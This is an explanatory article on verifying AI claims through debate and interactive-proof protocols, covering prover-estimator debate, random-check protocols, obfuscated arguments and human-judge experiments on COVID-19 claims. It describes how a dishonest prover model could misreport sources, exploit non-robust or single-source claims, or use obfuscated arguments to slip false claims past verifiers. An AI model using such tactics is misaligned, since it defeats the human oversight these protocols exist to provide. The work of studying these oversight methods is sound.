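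Now suppose that the results come from an expert who reads four real studies. The first three steps work as before. For the last step the verifier needs a value at x = 5 and y = 7, but no study has that number. One can extend the expert's four answers to a formula that has a value there, but that value is

24a − 28b − 30c + 35d

where a, b, c and d are the answers for studies 00, 01, 10 and 11. The verifier therefore has to ask the expert about all four. If it skipped one, the prover could change that answer and adjust every message to match, and nothing in the other three answers would reveal the change.

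Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle, which here represents the human judgement or outside database. Any solution therefore has to add something, such as a second prover or a restriction on the computation or the oracle.

### Two provers and one disputed step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, add a second prover who argues against the first. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

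1. The first prover carries out the procedure and writes down every step, including what it expects the oracle to answer.
2. The second prover points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, with at most one question to the oracle. It accepts the claim if the step is right and rejects it otherwise.

If the claim is false, the first prover's record must contain a wrong step, and an honest opponent can find it by carrying out the procedure too. For example, if the model misreports one of 300 studies on caffeine, its opponent names the study and the expert reads only that one. If the claim is true and the first prover is honest, the record contains no wrong step. The honest side therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

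For a procedure with T steps and oracle questions of length l, the theorem gives these costs, up to constant factors:

- Each honest prover needs time T log T, only slightly more than the procedure itself takes.
- The verifier needs time l log T.
- The verifier asks a constant number of oracle questions, however large T is.

The verifier must be able to look up single steps in the record without reading the rest. In another version, the first prover states what the computation looks like halfway through, and the second says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The prover can also propose the procedure. Its reasons for choosing that procedure then become part of the record, and the opponent can dispute them.

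People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so a further protocol allows the oracle's answers to vary. The first prover states the probability that a person would say "yes". For example, it might exclude a study and predict that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this, the verifier polls raters and checks whether the share is close enough to three-quarters. If the opponent doesn't dispute it, the two provers jointly generate a random number to decide which answer the procedure uses, so neither prover can choose the answer.

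Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore assumes a number K such that changing every oracle probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kε. The verifier then asks on the order of K² questions. It accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap.

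The constant is large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the verifier collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A more careful proof could presumably reduce this number greatly, but the theorem does not show that a few raters are enough.

### What debate assumes about the provers

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. If the second prover can't find the wrong step, or shares the first prover's false belief about a study, it will point to a correct step and the verifier will accept a false claim. Using two copies of one model ensures equal ability, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

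The honest prover must also be able to predict accurately what people would say about every study. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may assume more ability than models have.

The debates are meant mainly for training, during which people judge disputed steps. Once the model is in use, no person judges them. The user relies entirely on the second model and trusts an answer unless that model finds a flaw in it.

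### One prover and random questions

At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues presented an alternative that needs only one prover. Their first method requires the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose the procedure asks an expert whether each of 300 studies found a benefit from caffeine, and ends in "yes" if more than half did. If the expert says "yes" for 200 of them, one can reverse any 48 answers, or 16%, and still have a majority. The simplest protocol then works as follows:

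1. The prover carries out the whole procedure and records every oracle question and answer. It sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment to this record, which is short but prevents the prover from changing the record later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the procedure, using the answers in the record, ends in "yes".
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

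If the claim is false, more than a share ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. Otherwise, robustness would guarantee the same result as with the true answers, which is "no", and the prover could not give the proof in step 2. Each random check misses the errors with probability below 1 − ε, so 2/ε checks all miss them with probability below about 14%. For ε = 0.16 this takes 13 questions, and 18 questions bring the probability below 5%. The total number of studies makes no difference, as in the earlier sampling example.

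The next table lists the resources each of the four protocols uses, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the length of the oracle questions and the cryptographic overhead.

| Protocol | Oracle questions | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for robust computations, questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | σ(εLD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Proof for robust computations, later questions depend on earlier answers | σd/ε | σd(εLD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
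| Argument for robust computations | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Argument for low-degree oracles | 1 | n | log n |

Here n is the length of the input, L is the number of oracle questions in the full computation, D is the length of the computation's longest chain of dependent steps, and d is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers. The proofs have a soundness error of at most 2^-σ against any prover, while the arguments are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In all four protocols, the prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the computation.

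Questions that depend on earlier answers are common in practice, since a reviewer has to search for studies before assessing them. They also make cheating easier, because a few false answers early on can change which questions come later. In the second protocol, the prover therefore starts by sending a short checksum for each level of questions and answers. At most one of the records that differ only slightly from the right one can match the checksum, so the prover can't switch between them later.

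### Where a robust summary stops being robust

The majority claim is robust only because the literature clearly favors one side. If 150 of the 300 studies were positive, the claim that most are positive would be false, but a prover could make it look true by changing a single answer. Eighteen random checks would find that answer only about 6% of the time. Relying on these checks therefore requires knowing that the literature is not evenly divided, which is hardly possible before anyone has reviewed the studies.

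The verifier can avoid this assumption by requiring a larger majority than the claim states. Suppose it accepts "most studies are positive" only if the prover's record shows at least 200 positive studies. If the true number is 150 or fewer, at least 50 of the recorded answers must be false, and 17 random checks miss them all less than 5% of the time. The verifier is then likely to catch a false claim even when the true number is close to a majority, but an honest prover with 160 positive studies can't prove a true claim.

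No such adjustment helps when the claim depends on a single source. Suppose the model claims that caffeine is safe for students with heart conditions, and only one of the 300 studies included any such students. If the prover misreports that study, 18 random checks will miss it about 94% of the time. A verifier who knows which study matters can ask about it directly. A claim such as "none of the 300 studies found any harm" is harder to check, because any one of the studies could refute it. As with a single error in a biography, random checks would have to cover nearly all of the studies to find the exception reliably. In a debate, a competent opponent would name the study, and the verifier would need to ask the expert only one question.

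### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' second method drops the requirement of robustness. Instead, the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree, and the oracle must be able to answer questions at any point of that polynomial. In the example with four studies, the oracle would therefore provide the missing value at x = 5 and y = 7.

The prover combines all its questions into one polynomial, G, and all the answers into another, F. It commits to both and proves that the computation ends in "yes" with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, learns G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and asks the oracle just one question, whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If any answer in F is false, F differs from the correct polynomial, and the two can agree at only a few points. The verifier picks u from so many points that it will almost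 certainly notice the difference.

One question is therefore enough even if the claim depends on a single source. But ordinary databases do not answer questions of this kind, and an expert who has read 300 studies has no opinion about a study halfway between two of them. Chen and colleagues have not tested either method in practice, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

### Oracles that are wrong, inconsistent or manipulated

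All these protocols treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If the oracle is an expert who overlooks a common statistical error, an honest prover has to predict that mistake, and the protocol will confirm the wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some of the questions.

The single-prover protocol rejects a claim after one mismatch, so an expert who answers inconsistently can cause it to reject an honest prover. If the expert gives the same answer as before only 95% of the time, an honest prover passes all 18 checks only about 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and using the majority answer. With three independent experts who are each 95% consistent, the probability of passing rises to about 88%, but the verifier has to ask three times as many people. A web page that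 changes between the prover's search and the verifier's check has the same effect as an inconsistent expert.

Someone could also plant false sources. The prover and the verifier would then receive the same false answers, so no check would fail. Robustness limits the damage, but it doesn't reveal the false sources. If 40 of the 200 positive studies on caffeine were fraudulent and their real results were negative, the remaining 160 would still be a majority. If 60 were fraudulent, the majority would really be negative, but the false conclusion would still pass every check.

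### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate has a further weakness when the full record is too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post to the 2023 paper, considers models that take shortcuts people can't follow. Suppose a model reaches a conclusion in 1,000 steps, each of which would take a person 1,000 simpler steps to check. A record that people could judge would have a million steps. Having the model spell out only one step, chosen by its opponent, would reduce the total to 2,000, but this works only if the opponent can tell which step is wrong.

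Prime numbers provide the standard example. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose both provers know from this test that a number with hundreds of digits has a divisor, but the dishonest one claims that it is prime. The dishonest prover splits the range of possible divisors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The honest prover knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but to find out which, it would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that quickly. If it guesses, it will probably choose an interval without a divisor and lose.

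This is an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had also arisen in experiments. A literature review could have the same fault. A large new trial might convince both provers that the review's conclusion is wrong, even though neither could say which of the hundreds of small judgements in the review was mistaken.

The post suggests that the opponent could give the first prover a similar problem whose answer the opponent already knows. If the first prover can't solve it, there is little reason to trust its other answers. The post also describes cases where this test fails.

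### Estimates instead of accusations

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues no longer require the opponent to find the error. The opponent becomes an estimator, who only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
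4. The prover splits that subclaim further, and the process repeats until the question is simple enough for a person to answer.

In each round, the prover receives a reward if it correctly identifies in which direction the estimate is wrong, and the reward is larger when the error is larger. The protocol measures the error against the estimator's new probabilities, except in the last round, when it uses the person's judgement.

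Suppose the dishonest prover presents its ten intervals, exactly one of which contains a divisor. The estimator rates the number as not prime and gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover can gain very little, even though nobody has found the divisor.

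A dishonest estimator can use the same strategy against a true claim. If ten subclaims are all true and all necessary, it can say that exactly one is false, reject the conclusion, and still be off by only 10 points on each. The majority claim about caffeine is much harder to attack. To deny that most of the 300 studies are positive, the estimator has to reverse at least 50 of the 200 positive ones, so its estimates for those 200 are off by an average of 25 points. The honest prover can pick one of those studies and earn a substantial reward.

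Stability makes this difference precise. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing from its true answer. The value of ρ is 4 for the majority claim and 10 for a claim that requires ten subclaims to all be true. The original 2025 paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

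For a debate with d rounds of splitting and q subclaims in each, the corrected theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: a prover that knows the right answer to every subclaim and uses a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η can be as small as one likes.

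Together they mean that a prover earns more by being right. Stability is needed only for the first part, so an unstable argument may cause a true claim to be rejected but doesn't help a false one. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, by contrast, soundness depends on robustness.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but it grows with q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims and n is the length of the question. Each additional subclaim multiplies the effort by more than eight. With ten subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about a billion, so a single round could not use 300 studies as subclaims.

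The guarantee is also about average rewards over many questions. It gives developers a reason to train models with such debates, but it does not bound the probability that a particular false claim will be accepted. The paper contains no experiments.

### What people conclude after a debate

Even a perfect debate protocol depends on its human judges. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions for debate to succeed.

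In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge factual claims after a debate. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with access to reference sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Each condition had 448 sessions, and judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

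| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser | 61% | 60% |
| One adviser who argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser who argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows follow from the paper's more detailed figures. A single adviser was very persuasive whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong cancelled out. Debate did better on average because judges always heard the case for the right answer.

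Rahman and colleagues' comparison depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate with the adviser than with a debate. Current models are right more often than that on many kinds of question. But people who listened to a wrong adviser would still be wrong 63% of the time, and a verifier is supposed to protect them in those cases.

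Judges with mainstream views were about 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy with a single adviser. For sceptical judges, the difference was about 5 points and not statistically significant. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancy, but still not reliable. Their Brier score, which measures the gap between confidence and results (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

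Language models can also act as judges. Without special instructions, they were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. When told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, they were right 78.5% of the time.

These debates were free exchanges of arguments, with no written record of every step and no rule that the judge must settle one disputed step, so the results don't test the theorems. They suggest that hearing an opponent is useful, but because 30% of verdicts were still wrong, they don't support treating a judge's verdict as a proof.

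*Confirmation bias* studied the more common situation in which the adviser is usually right. In its first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers while chatting with GPT-3.5. People who used the model were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read its arguments for both answers. They would have done at least as well by accepting the model's own answers, which were right 75% of the time.

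The main experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and let them search the web. Each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. Half also received questions from the model that were meant to help them check its answer. The model's questions made no overall difference, and both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

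The same paper re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models on their own. On questions of factual knowledge, people who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. This fits a simple strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. That strategy can raise average accuracy, but it leaves the model's claims unchecked when the user doesn't already know the answer.
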